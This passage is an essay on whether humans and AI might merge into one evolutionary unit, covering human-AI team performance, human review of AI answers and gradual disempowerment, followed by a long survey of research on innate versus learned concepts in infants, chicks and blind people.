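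Even while people stay in charge, breeding gives them only partial control. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the domestication argument, points out that dogs still bite and resist going to the vet after thousands of years of selection. Domestication also doesn't guarantee safety, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal.

### Could people and AI evolve as one unit?

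Premise 1 would be much stronger if selection acted on people and AI systems together. The combinations that worked best would then spread, and neither partner could do well alone. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) works out what this would require in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He starts from the idea of a Darwinian individual, a member of a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on traits that affect how well their offspring do. A honeybee qualifies, and so does a whole colony, because colonies differ from one another and found new colonies that resemble them.

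Several times in the history of life, such individuals have joined to form larger ones. Genes combined into chromosomes, two ancient microbes merged into the complex cell, and single cells formed multicellular bodies. Each time, the parts lost most of their ability to reproduce on their own. Biologists usually study mergers between lineages that already existed, but Rainey considers cases where a lineage produces the new part itself, which he calls autogenic. AI could be such a case, since people make it. A lineage's product can also become a separate lineage that harms it. Some contagious cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils began as the cells of a single animal and now spread from one animal to another.

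Rainey describes three ways in which people and AI might become entangled:

- **Lasting infrastructure.** Large AI systems coordinate human affairs without reproducing. Engineers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, as they do in today's language models. The systems change which people do well, but people remain the only ones having offspring.
- **Self-copying AI.** AI systems reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with people, as different species do in symbiosis. The partners' interests can conflict, so each needs ways to punish or abandon a partner that cheats.
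- **Inherited AI.** Every child receives an AI system derived from the parents' systems. The system doesn't have to enter the genome, because a law or custom that reliably passes it on is enough.

Lasting infrastructure alone would not create a new Darwinian individual, because natural selection can shape a combination of person and AI only if the combination has offspring that resemble it. Suppose half the mothers in a population use assistant A and half use assistant B. Mothers with A raise 2.2 children on average, mothers with B raise 2.0, and every child gets a copy of the mother's assistant. After ten generations, 72 percent of people have A. If children instead chose their assistants without regard to their mothers', the larger families would not spread A.

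A human generation takes about 25 years, while AI companies replace their models within months. A child would probably inherit the family's stored data and settings, then use them with a newer model. Selection between families would have little effect on that model, which would change mainly because of what companies and their customers choose.

Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), describes an experiment in selection on combinations. It used 60 small communities of bacteria, each containing a red strain and a green strain that differed only in their fluorescent protein. Every 48 hours, the experimenters discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each survivor. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities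 closest to an equal mix, both strains survived.

If people turned out to be the slower partner, selection on the combination could protect them in the same way. But the red bacteria survived because the experimenters had decided that a good community needed both colours, and customers who look only at price and results don't require the combination to include people.

Even a protected partner may not be in charge. The complex cell formed from two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could likewise become an essential but subordinate part of a human-AI individual. The AI's human origin "would confer no protection", because selection on the whole doesn't depend on where the parts came from.

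Rainey had already used the comparison in an article with the biologist Michael Hochberg. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that competitive and economic pressures, and not design alone, could produce an AI system embedded throughout human society. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the article, *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), lists early signs such as AI's influence on people's partners, jobs and schooling, and describes a possible future in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles the information. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), people could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates. Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts lost their autonomy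 in earlier transitions but more complex and stable forms of life resulted. That fairly describes the whole cell, but someone deciding whether to become a part has reason to care about the lost autonomy.

Firms might reach this point sooner than families. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't usually reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, it could copy that system to another city and recruit new staff there. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects such firms to hire, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines. Franchises already copy themselves to some extent by sending out manuals and managers, so AI may speed up an existing process. But staff are the most replaceable part of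 a franchise, as they would be in a firm whose routines were stored in its AI.

Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) notes that Rainey's paper doesn't predict a merger. Even if one happened, it would not establish the continuity argument's conclusion. Children are different people from their parents, so inheritance continues a lineage rather than a person. Hanson has this kind of lineage in mind when he calls AIs humanity's descendants. The combined human and AI also would not have to be a single agent. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) replies to Rainey and Hochberg that a group can evolve as a unit without thinking as one. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from using AI as an external tool to jointly maintaining memories of events that both partners can use and revise. Nobody has shown that any human-AI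 pair has reached the highest level.

### Would people merge with AI by default?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks AI systems would not remain extensions of people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he observes that people have never merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops. Surgeons could implant a gun in someone's arm, but it would be a terrible idea, and having a calculator implanted in your head is not much better than holding one. He argues that a real merger with AI would require rewiring the brain so much that it would be unclear in what sense it was still one's own.

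The historical claim is too strong. Many people have pacemakers or cochlear implants, and people who accept the extended mind thesis would say that notebooks have been parts of minds for centuries. But these implants mostly make up for a body part that doesn't work properly. Healthy people rarely have surgery to gain an ability they could get from something they carry, so Alexander is right that a brain implant has to offer much more than convenience.

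Alexander also argues that merging with AI wouldn't keep people competitive. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs alone. Now, Alexander says, the human adds nothing. He thinks people with AI might outperform AI alone for a similar period in other fields, but he expects that period to end before anyone knows how to merge a brain with an AI system. The few eccentrics who merged later would still be behind AI, though by slightly less than everyone else.

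The chess history broadly supports him, although the period was probably longer than ten years. Kasparov played an early match between human-computer teams in 1998. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were skilled at running the programs and deciding which one to trust. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that at a similar event in 2014, teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42. Those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many of each entered, but they suggest that people could still contribute 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. Programs have improved enormously since then. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days, nearly every game now ends in a draw, so a person can add very little.

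Chess is also unusually easy for a machine to take over, because the rules never change and every game has a clear result, while a manager or a nurse has to deal with goals that people haven't fully stated. And the people on the chess teams worked with the program through a keyboard. A brain that shared its workings with the program might have contributed something the program lacked, though nobody has shown what.

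### How well people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

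The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, the AI was right about fake hotel reviews 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the team 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

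These studies are now mainly of historical interest, because most of them tested older systems that chose among fixed options. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 measurements from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 measurements, because few experiments also tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments.

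In the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so the work is an example of the delegation it studies. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so many probably tested models well behind those of late 2026.

Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but there is a plausible reason why it might. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) analyse rules for combining two partners' answers according to how confident each partner is. If the partners make too many of the same mistakes, no such rule can beat the better partner. The exact limit is uncertain for highly accurate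 partners because the paper's formula and its explanation conflict. The result doesn't apply to partners who reach new answers by talking to each other.

Whether people will keep adding something therefore depends on how much work they still do better than AI. In medical diagnosis, that amount is shrinking fast. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports a study in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 difficult published cases, the system was right 83.2 percent of the time and doctors with reference materials 36.1 percent. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 percent. The system's tests also cost an estimated third to half as much as the doctors' tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better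 at Diagnosing*.

The cases were simulations, and the doctors worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that specialists or medical teams would normally handle such difficult cases. But the results fit with a study of real emergency patients by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The AI model in that study matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients and making decisions about their care, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

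People have more of an advantage in work with less clearly defined answers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Professionals still did better on most projects, but the AI success rate had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

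In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. A researcher who can spot these failures still has a lot to contribute. If the 2024 pattern holds, a human-AI team should do better at this kind of work than either partner alone, though the change in the Remote Labor Index suggests that this advantage may not last long.

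### When a reviewer makes the AI worse

Many organisations plan to keep a person in charge by having someone review the AI's answers. Suppose an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects 30 percent of its errors but changes 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 30 of the AI's 100 errors and spoils 45 of its 900 right answers. The review therefore lowers accuracy from 90 percent to 88.5 percent.

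If the AI's accuracy is *a*, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of its errors but makes a share *s* of its right answers wrong, the team's accuracy is *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*. The reviewer raises accuracy only if *s* is less than *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*. In the table, the AI improves while the reviewer stays the same.

| AI's accuracy | Team's accuracy with this reviewer | Spoiling rate below which the reviewer helps |
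|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 91.75% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 94.35% | 0.3% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but improves the results of the 80 percent system and makes those of the 99 percent system much worse. In practice, fixing 30 percent of the errors would probably also get harder as the AI improved, because the remaining errors would be the subtle ones.

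In the hotel experiment, the team's accuracy at spotting fake reviews was four percentage points lower than the AI's alone, so people must have changed at least 5.5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. In the bird experiment, the team's accuracy was 17 points higher than the AI's, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. Suppose a doctor could correct 30 percent of the errors made by a system as accurate as Microsoft's on the difficult cases. To be more accurate together than the system alone, the doctor would have to reject fewer than about 6 percent of its correct diagnoses.

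Reviewing fewer answers can solve much of the problem. Suppose the 99 percent system marks 20 of its 1,000 answers as doubtful, and eight of those are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the 20 fixes 2.4 errors on average and makes 0.6 right answers wrong, which raises the team's accuracy from 99 to 99.18 percent. The person is still useful, but reviews only the 2 percent of cases that the AI marks.

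Enhancing people with AI could make them better at reviewing AI systems, as long as it improved their judgement without making them think too much like the system they were checking. A reviewer whose implant ran the same model as that system might miss the same errors. They would then rarely have reason to overrule the system, and their review would add little. An AI system that is part of a person may therefore be poor at checking other AI systems of the same kind.

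### Why people might stay anyway

Who gets the work depends on more than accuracy. As Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024, law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and then it matters more whether a person with AI does better than the person alone than whether the two do better than the AI alone. A court may require a human judge even if software would reach more consistent verdicts. Ownership can also keep people in control, since shareholders don't have to be better than the staff at any task. A patient may trust a diagnosis only after a doctor has explained it. Some people also prefer other people to machines. The public still follows human chess champions, although programs have been stronger than any human for decades.

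These are good reasons to expect that people will keep some roles, including well-paid ones. They give less support to premise 1, because a judge, a shareholder and a chess champion can all keep their positions while the AI systems around them remain separate. Preference supports the premise most directly. Someone may want to understand a proof or write a novel, and not only to have the result, so they will pay for technology that makes them more capable even if an agent would be faster. A market for real extensions could therefore last indefinitely, but it would resemble the market for musical instruments. People still buy instruments although recordings are cheaper and usually better played, but most of the music they hear is recorded.

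"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that even these protections may weaken. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems did most of the work, that need would shrink, and so would people's power to insist on laws that favour them. This could happen without anyone seizing control, because firms and ministries would hand over one decision after another as AI came to handle them better, and those that refused would fall behind. Boudry and Friederich quote a similar prediction from Hendrycks, that people "will cede more and more decision-making" to AI because of economic or national competition.

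In one of Boudry and Friederich's examples, regulation and liability made aviation safer despite intense competition. But airlines depended on their passengers, who had votes, money and the option of not flying. People would have less influence over an economy that no longer needed their work, though they could keep some through ownership and the vote. Rules they adopted while they were still needed might last, particularly if every major competitor had to follow them. If only one country required human review, its decisions would be slower and, with reviewers like the one in the example, it would make more mistakes.

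Such rules would also have to specify what the person does. If a law required a doctor to approve every diagnosis, a hospital could comply by hiring doctors who approve them all without reading them. The doctors would keep their jobs, but the AI making the diagnoses would be no more a part of the doctors than a colleague whose letters they sign.

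## How much of the human ability to form concepts was built by evolution?

Natural selection has been shaping vertebrate brains for about 500 million years, while customers and firms have been selecting AI systems for a few decades at most. Enhancement would start from human brains, which are products of that evolutionary history. If people's concepts come mostly from that history, an AI successor that lacks it may not categorize things as people do. If they come mostly from learning, a machine with the right experience could acquire them too.

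A concept is a mental representation of a kind of thing, a property or a relation, which a thinker can apply to new cases and combine with other concepts. A child who has the concept of a dog can recognise an unfamiliar breed, expect it to bark, and think that there is no dog in the garden. An automatic door can react to people without having a concept of a person. Many experiments on animals and infants measure only reactions, which are not enough to show that the subject has a concept.

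Evolution could contribute to a concept in four ways. In the case of faces, for example, it might supply:

- **Ready-made content.** A newborn could have a rough template of a face, such as two dark patches above a third.
- **Learning machinery.** The brain could be especially quick to learn the differences between one face and another.
- **Drives.** Babies could find faces rewarding to look at, and so see enough of them to learn.
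- **A body.** A newborn's eyes focus best at about the distance of a feeding parent's face.

Most disputes about innate concepts arise because people mean different things by "innate". Someone who calls the concept of a face innate because newborns look at faces can agree with someone who calls it learned because newborns don't recognise their grandfathers.

### Are concepts inherited, built or taught?

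The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the most extreme position, arguing in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a basic concept. To learn what the made-up word "dax" means, a child has to guess that it applies to, say, red squares and then check the guess against examples. But a child who can make that guess can already think about red squares. Learning can therefore combine concepts but cannot add basic ones. Fodor also thought that most everyday concepts are basic, because attempts to define them fail. Painting something seems to mean covering it with paint, yet an explosion in a paint factory could cover the workers without painting them. If the concept of a carburettor has no definition either, people must be born with it, and experience only triggers it.

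The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have prepared people for carburettors. Fodor could reply that "innate" means only "not learned", since his argument concerns the logic of learning, not biology. But then the argument provides little evidence about what evolution designed. Its weakest premise is that all learning consists of testing guesses. Experience might change a brain so that it can represent a new idea without first having framed that idea as a guess.

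The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues more narrowly that people start with core knowledge, a small set of largely unlearned systems for representing objects, number, places, agents and social partners. Her evidence is that these abilities appear early, that other animals share them, and that each has limits that persist in adults. The object system, for instance, can track only about three or four things at once. Unlike Fodor, Spelke can say that children learn about carburettors, using their core knowledge of solid objects.

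Susan Carey, another psychologist, tries to explain how children acquire concepts that core knowledge does not contain. Her main example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) is exact number. Infants can track up to three objects and compare larger quantities approximately, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven. Children first learn "one, two, three, four" as a meaningless list. They work out what "one" means, then "two" some months later, then "three". Eventually they notice that each word in the list means one more object than the word before it, which gives them a meaning for every number word they can recite.

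This would answer Fodor, because the child ends up with a concept the earlier systems could not express. Lance Rips and colleagues objected that the child's evidence also fits a number system that starts again after the last number word the child knows. A child who never considers that possibility may already have some idea that numbers go on. The objection is fair, but experience with number words clearly matters. Pierre Pica and colleagues reported in 2004 that the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with no exact words for numbers above about five, could compare and add large quantities approximately but had trouble with exact arithmetic beyond four or five.

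Cecilia Heyes gives culture an even larger role. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that genetic evolution made people more sociable, more attentive to faces and voices, and better at learning in general. In her view, children learn most distinctively human ways of thinking from other people, including language, imitation and understanding other minds. Her clearest example is reading. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a reading system to have evolved, yet literate adults have a brain region that responds selectively to written words. A specialised brain region is therefore poor evidence that the ability it supports evolved genetically.

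Heyes and Spelke could agree that evolution supplied drives and learning machinery. They disagree mainly about how much conceptual content it supplied. The fact that people learn to read cannot settle that question for older abilities, such as keeping track of a hidden object.

### Baum's compact program

The computer scientist Eric Baum argues that evolution produced most of what people credit to individual learning. *What is Thought?* (Baum, 2004) compares the genome to a program's source code and the brain to the program in executable form. Baum relies on the machine learning principle that a short rule accounting for many observations will probably hold for new ones. Someone could store the first thousand multiples of seven as a long list or as an instruction to keep adding seven, but only the instruction gives the next number.

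Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's very rough estimate that 10³⁵ creatures lived during the evolutionary search that led to humans. What made some of them succeed had to fit into a genome whose useful content Baum puts at about 80 million bits (10 megabytes), less than half of Kurzweil's estimate. Baum thinks that such a short program could work in so many situations only if it exploited real regularities in the world.

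Children then learn quickly because the program restricts what they consider. Baum writes that learning a language mostly means learning "labels for complex computational modules" that the mind already has or is strongly disposed to build. A child who hears the word "behind" would not have to discover from scratch that one thing can hide another. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* says Baum thinks the genome also supplies ways of evaluating outcomes, so it provides drives as well as modules.

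Baum also checks whether evolution had enough trials to find the program. With a limit of 10³⁵ trials, an exhaustive search could cover only programs up to about 116 bits long. If a better search could find a good program of *n* bits in *n*⁴ trials, a program of 80 million bits would take about 4 × 10³¹ trials, well within the limit. But the result depends heavily on the assumed exponent. With *n*⁵, the search would need about 3 × 10³⁹ trials, about 30,000 times the limit. Evolution could therefore have found the program if its search was efficient enough, but nobody has measured how efficient it was.

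Laakso, in a review of *What Is Thought?*, objects that WinZip also compresses data, and nobody thinks it understands the files. Baum can answer that WinZip does nothing with what it compresses, whereas the program in the genome has to keep an animal alive. It is harder to answer Laakso's complaint that Baum calls human concepts "biased in" without explaining what that means. If the genome contains the concepts themselves, Baum's view is close to Fodor's, but if it only makes some things easier to learn, much of his view is compatible with Heyes's.

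Baum does largely agree with Heyes about what makes people different from other apes. He attributes the difference mostly to nurture, particularly to the useful ideas that people have accumulated and passed on through language. The evolved program he describes would therefore explain why a child so easily understands "behind", but not where the concept of a mortgage came from.

### What fits into 750 megabytes

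The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four values, which requires 2 bits, so the genome holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, according to *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024). At 1,000 or more synapses (connections) per neuron, the brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, though some estimates are several times higher.

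One bit per synapse could record whether a connection is strong or weak, but not where it goes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculates in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that specifying the neuron at the other end takes about 37 bits.

| | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| All possible connections among a small worm's 302 neurons | 9 × 10⁴ | 11 kilobytes |
| Baum's estimate of the useful human genome | 8 × 10⁷ | 10 megabytes |
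| Whole human genome | 6 × 10⁹ | 750 megabytes |
| One bit for each of 100 trillion synapses | 10¹⁴ | 12.5 terabytes |
| The destination of each synapse | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 460 terabytes |

The human genome is too small to contain a wiring list for the brain. It is about 17,000 times too small to hold even one bit per synapse, and about 600,000 times too small to list where each synapse connects. In contrast, the genome of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could hold a complete wiring list many times over, and genetically similar worms have nearly the same wiring.

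Neither Kurzweil's byte count nor the shortage of space in the genome shows that people inherit few concepts. A rule such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" fits on one line and can wire a grid of any size. The genome likewise contains rules for growing a brain, though short rules can specify only fairly regular structure.

Specifying concepts might also take far less space in the genome than specifying synapses. Suppose, for illustration, that the rules for growing one concept took 1,000 bits. Then 50,000 concepts would need 6.25 megabytes, less than 1 percent of the genome, so the calculation doesn't refute even Fodor's view. It doesn't support his view either, because having room for such rules isn't evidence that the genome contains them. Much of the genome also helps to build the liver, the skin and the rest of the body.

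### Squeezing a network through a genome

The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks it may be useful, because a genome with too little room for details has to preserve wiring rules that work in many situations. He notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so evolution could have produced a larger human genome. This is weak evidence that the bottleneck is useful, because large genomes often consist mostly of repeated sequences.

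He also argues that most animal behaviour is innate. One species of deer mouse digs long, complex burrows, and a related species digs simpler ones. Young raised by mothers of the other species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. In other cases the genome supplies a framework that experience fills in. Young rats start forming a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but they have to learn which places belong on it.

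Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with artificial neural networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They trained a large network briefly on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce its connections. The genomic network takes the labels of any two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers rebuilt the large network from these outputs, trained it a little more, and repeated the cycle.

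In a test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network with 636,010 adjustable numbers was grown from a genomic network with only 1,973. Before any training of its own, the large network identified 94 percent of digits correctly, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained network and 10 percent for guessing. When the genomic network had only 613 numbers, the score was still 79 percent. Compression also improved the behaviour of a simulated cheetah, which ran normally instead of often learning to move forward by tumbling or sliding on its back.

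A compact genome can therefore carry specific skills, which removes one objection to innate content. The evidence that it also improves learning is mixed. In one test on photographs, the compressed networks started ahead but learned no faster than networks trained from scratch. A network grown for digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one with random connections. Another, grown for everyday objects, matched a full copy of the original connections when transferred to house numbers, although it had 92 times fewer parameters.

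These experiments are still far from biology. The largest compression that preserved good performance was by a factor of about 3,500, in a video game, while the human brain would need a factor of hundreds of thousands. The method also writes what each network has learned back into its genome, which animals can't do. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to networks with internal feedback and reports that they performed as well as directly trained ones on two tasks, with far more compressible connections. Experiments on animals are needed to determine whether real animals inherit content.

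### Chicks raised in artificial worlds

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, so experimenters can control everything a chick has seen and then observe where it goes. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) used this to test object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when out of sight (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*). They hatched eight chicks in darkness and kept each one for four days in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one that moved around on screens and was never hidden. *Computational origins of shape perception* describes a similar chamber, where the food was loose grain because grain doesn't behave like a solid object.

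Chicks become attached to the first moving thing they see and try to stay near it. In an experiment with eight chicks, from the fifth day, this object sometimes moved behind one of two virtual screens and stayed there for two minutes. All eight spent more of the first minute near the correct screen. In a harder version, a screen moved in front of the object and carried it away unseen, and seven of the eight still chose correctly. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small number of birds.

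Another eight chicks saw an object pass behind screens thousands of times. For four of them it always came out from behind the same screen, and for the other four it always came out from behind the opposite one, as if it had teleported. When the object later stayed hidden, all eight searched where it had disappeared, even though the second four had never seen it come back from there.

A simpler rule, "go to whatever it disappeared behind", would explain these results without any concept of a lasting object. But the chicks still wouldn't have learned that rule from watching things disappear, and contrary evidence didn't change it. People are more flexible. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports that adults and children aged four to six changed their predictions after seeing a few impossible events on a screen. They may have been learning about the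 screen rather than real objects, but either way they could set the principle aside.

Even chicks need some experience. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks that watched an object jump visibly from place to place developed poorer object permanence. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* compares 11 chicks raised with an object with ordinary surfaces and 12 raised with a line drawing of one. It concludes that chicks need to see surfaces to develop normal recognition.

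Faces show a similar combination. *Face processing in animal models* reports that some neurons in chicks that had never seen a face responded more strongly to an upright face-like pattern than to an inverted or scrambled one. *Face detection mechanisms* reports a brain response to face-like patterns in human babies one to four days old. Those babies could already have learned something from the faces around them, which *The Evolution of Social Orienting* points out is impossible for chicks kept in the dark.

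The inherited part may be only a rough pattern. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that three monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the brain regions that normally specialise in faces. They did develop regions for hands, which they saw all the time. Other monkeys raised without seeing faces preferred to look at faces when they first saw them, so an early preference may not depend on those regions.

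An ability that is present at hatching could also have developed through activity or experience in the egg. Rugani, Macchinizzi and colleagues found that light reaching the embryo changed how chicks later dealt with number (*Prenatal light exposure affects number sense and the mental number line*, 2025). Wood and colleagues suggest that object permanence may develop from waves of activity that cross the retina before birth and resemble moving objects. If so, the genome supplies both the activity the brain learns from and the learning rule, which makes inherited content hard to separate from learning machinery.

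### What infants know, and which findings replicate

Experimenters usually study what babies understand by measuring how long they look at things. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that object permanence appears at eight or nine months, because younger babies don't search for a hidden toy. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards like a drawbridge, with a box in its path. The babies looked longer when the screen swung all the way down, as though the box had vanished, than when it stopped at the box. They may therefore have known the box was still there, even if babies of that age can't organise a search.

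Looking times are hard to interpret, because a long look could mean surprise, interest or confusion. Pupil widening might be a better sign of surprise. But in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) found no consistent widening when 21 infants watched impossible events involving actions, numbers and solid objects. The sample was too small to overturn the looking studies, but pupil measurements have not yet confirmed them.

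The evidence that infants can roughly compare numbers is stronger than the evidence that they can do arithmetic. *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (Xu and Spelke, 2000) found that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 without relying on other visual differences, but could not tell 8 from 12. Karen Wynn's better-known 1992 experiment tested addition and subtraction. In the addition test, babies saw one Mickey Mouse figure, then a screen hid it and a second figure was added behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was one figure than if there were two.

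Wynn's results only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.046 and *p* = 0.047), which Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019) treats as a warning sign. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, combined 12 studies and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. They thought journals had probably favoured positive results, but that correcting for this would still leave a smaller effect. Even a real effect wouldn't prove that babies do arithmetic, because a baby tracking two separate objects would also be surprised to find only one.

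Large replications have since changed what we know about other abilities. In the ManyBabies Consortium, more than 200 laboratories run the same experiments on infants. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews its first ten years. A study in 67 laboratories confirmed that babies prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults use with them, which supports the idea of an early drive to attend to speech. Experience also plays a part, because the study used American recordings and babies growing up with North American English showed a stronger preference than other babies did.

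The results for rule learning were very different. In 1999 Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti", then tested them with new syllables in the same or a different pattern. Across three experiments, 46 of 48 infants listened longer to the different pattern, and many psychologists took this as proof that babies can learn abstract rules. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) tested 839 infants in 30 laboratories and analysed data from 650. It found strong statistical evidence of no effect, and 30 of the 31 samples showed no sign of rule learning.

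Another project tested whether babies prefer a character who helps someone up a hill to one who pushes them down. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, analysed the choices of 567 infants from 37 laboratories. The babies chose the helper 49.34 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The effect may depend on the method, because *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that older babies looked longer at helpers in a different scene, though that project was much smaller.

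After the failed replication, the classic experiment is no longer good evidence that babies have the machinery for learning rules at seven months. The replication doesn't show that they lack it, since they go on to learn grammar and so must learn rules at some point. Babies' failure to prefer helpers casts doubt on the claim that this social preference is innate. None of the first four ManyBabies projects tested object permanence or number, so the case for those abilities in humans still depends on smaller studies, though the chick experiments support it.

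### Colour without sight

Studies of people blind from birth can test how much the body contributes to a concept. John Locke thought a blind person could learn the word "scarlet" but never understand it. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described Kelli, a blind child who used "look" and "see" sensibly by the age of three. When someone told her to look up, she reached upwards with her hands, while sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads. Kelli had adapted the concept of looking to the way she explored things, but she also understood that other people look with their eyes.

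Blind adults know a great deal about what verbs of sight mean. In 2019 Marina Bedny and colleagues asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. For verbs of sight, the two groups' answers were indistinguishable. Both groups knew that staring lasts longer than glancing, and both distinguished a steady glow from a flash.

The same year, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny compared what blind and sighted people know about the appearance of animals. The groups largely agreed about size, shape and texture but disagreed about colour. Sighted people find colour the easiest of these to describe, so blind people should have done best on colour if they had learned about appearance by memorising descriptions. Instead, they seemed to infer appearance from the kind of animal, which works for texture (bats are mammals, so they have fur) but helps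 little with colour.

Two years later, Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow, but just as good at explaining colour. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, because nature or function fixes the colour of bananas and stop signs but not of cars. Blind people had learned a theory of colour from conversation and inference, without the experience that Locke thought essential.

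People born blind still don't know what yellow looks like. Richard Held and colleagues showed in 2011 that links between the senses also need visual experience. They tested five children and teenagers soon after surgery for blindness from birth. After feeling an object, the patients could pick it out by sight from a pair only 58 percent of the time, not much better than chance. They improved within days. Evolution had evidently given them the ability to learn the connections between sight and touch quickly, but not the connections themselves.

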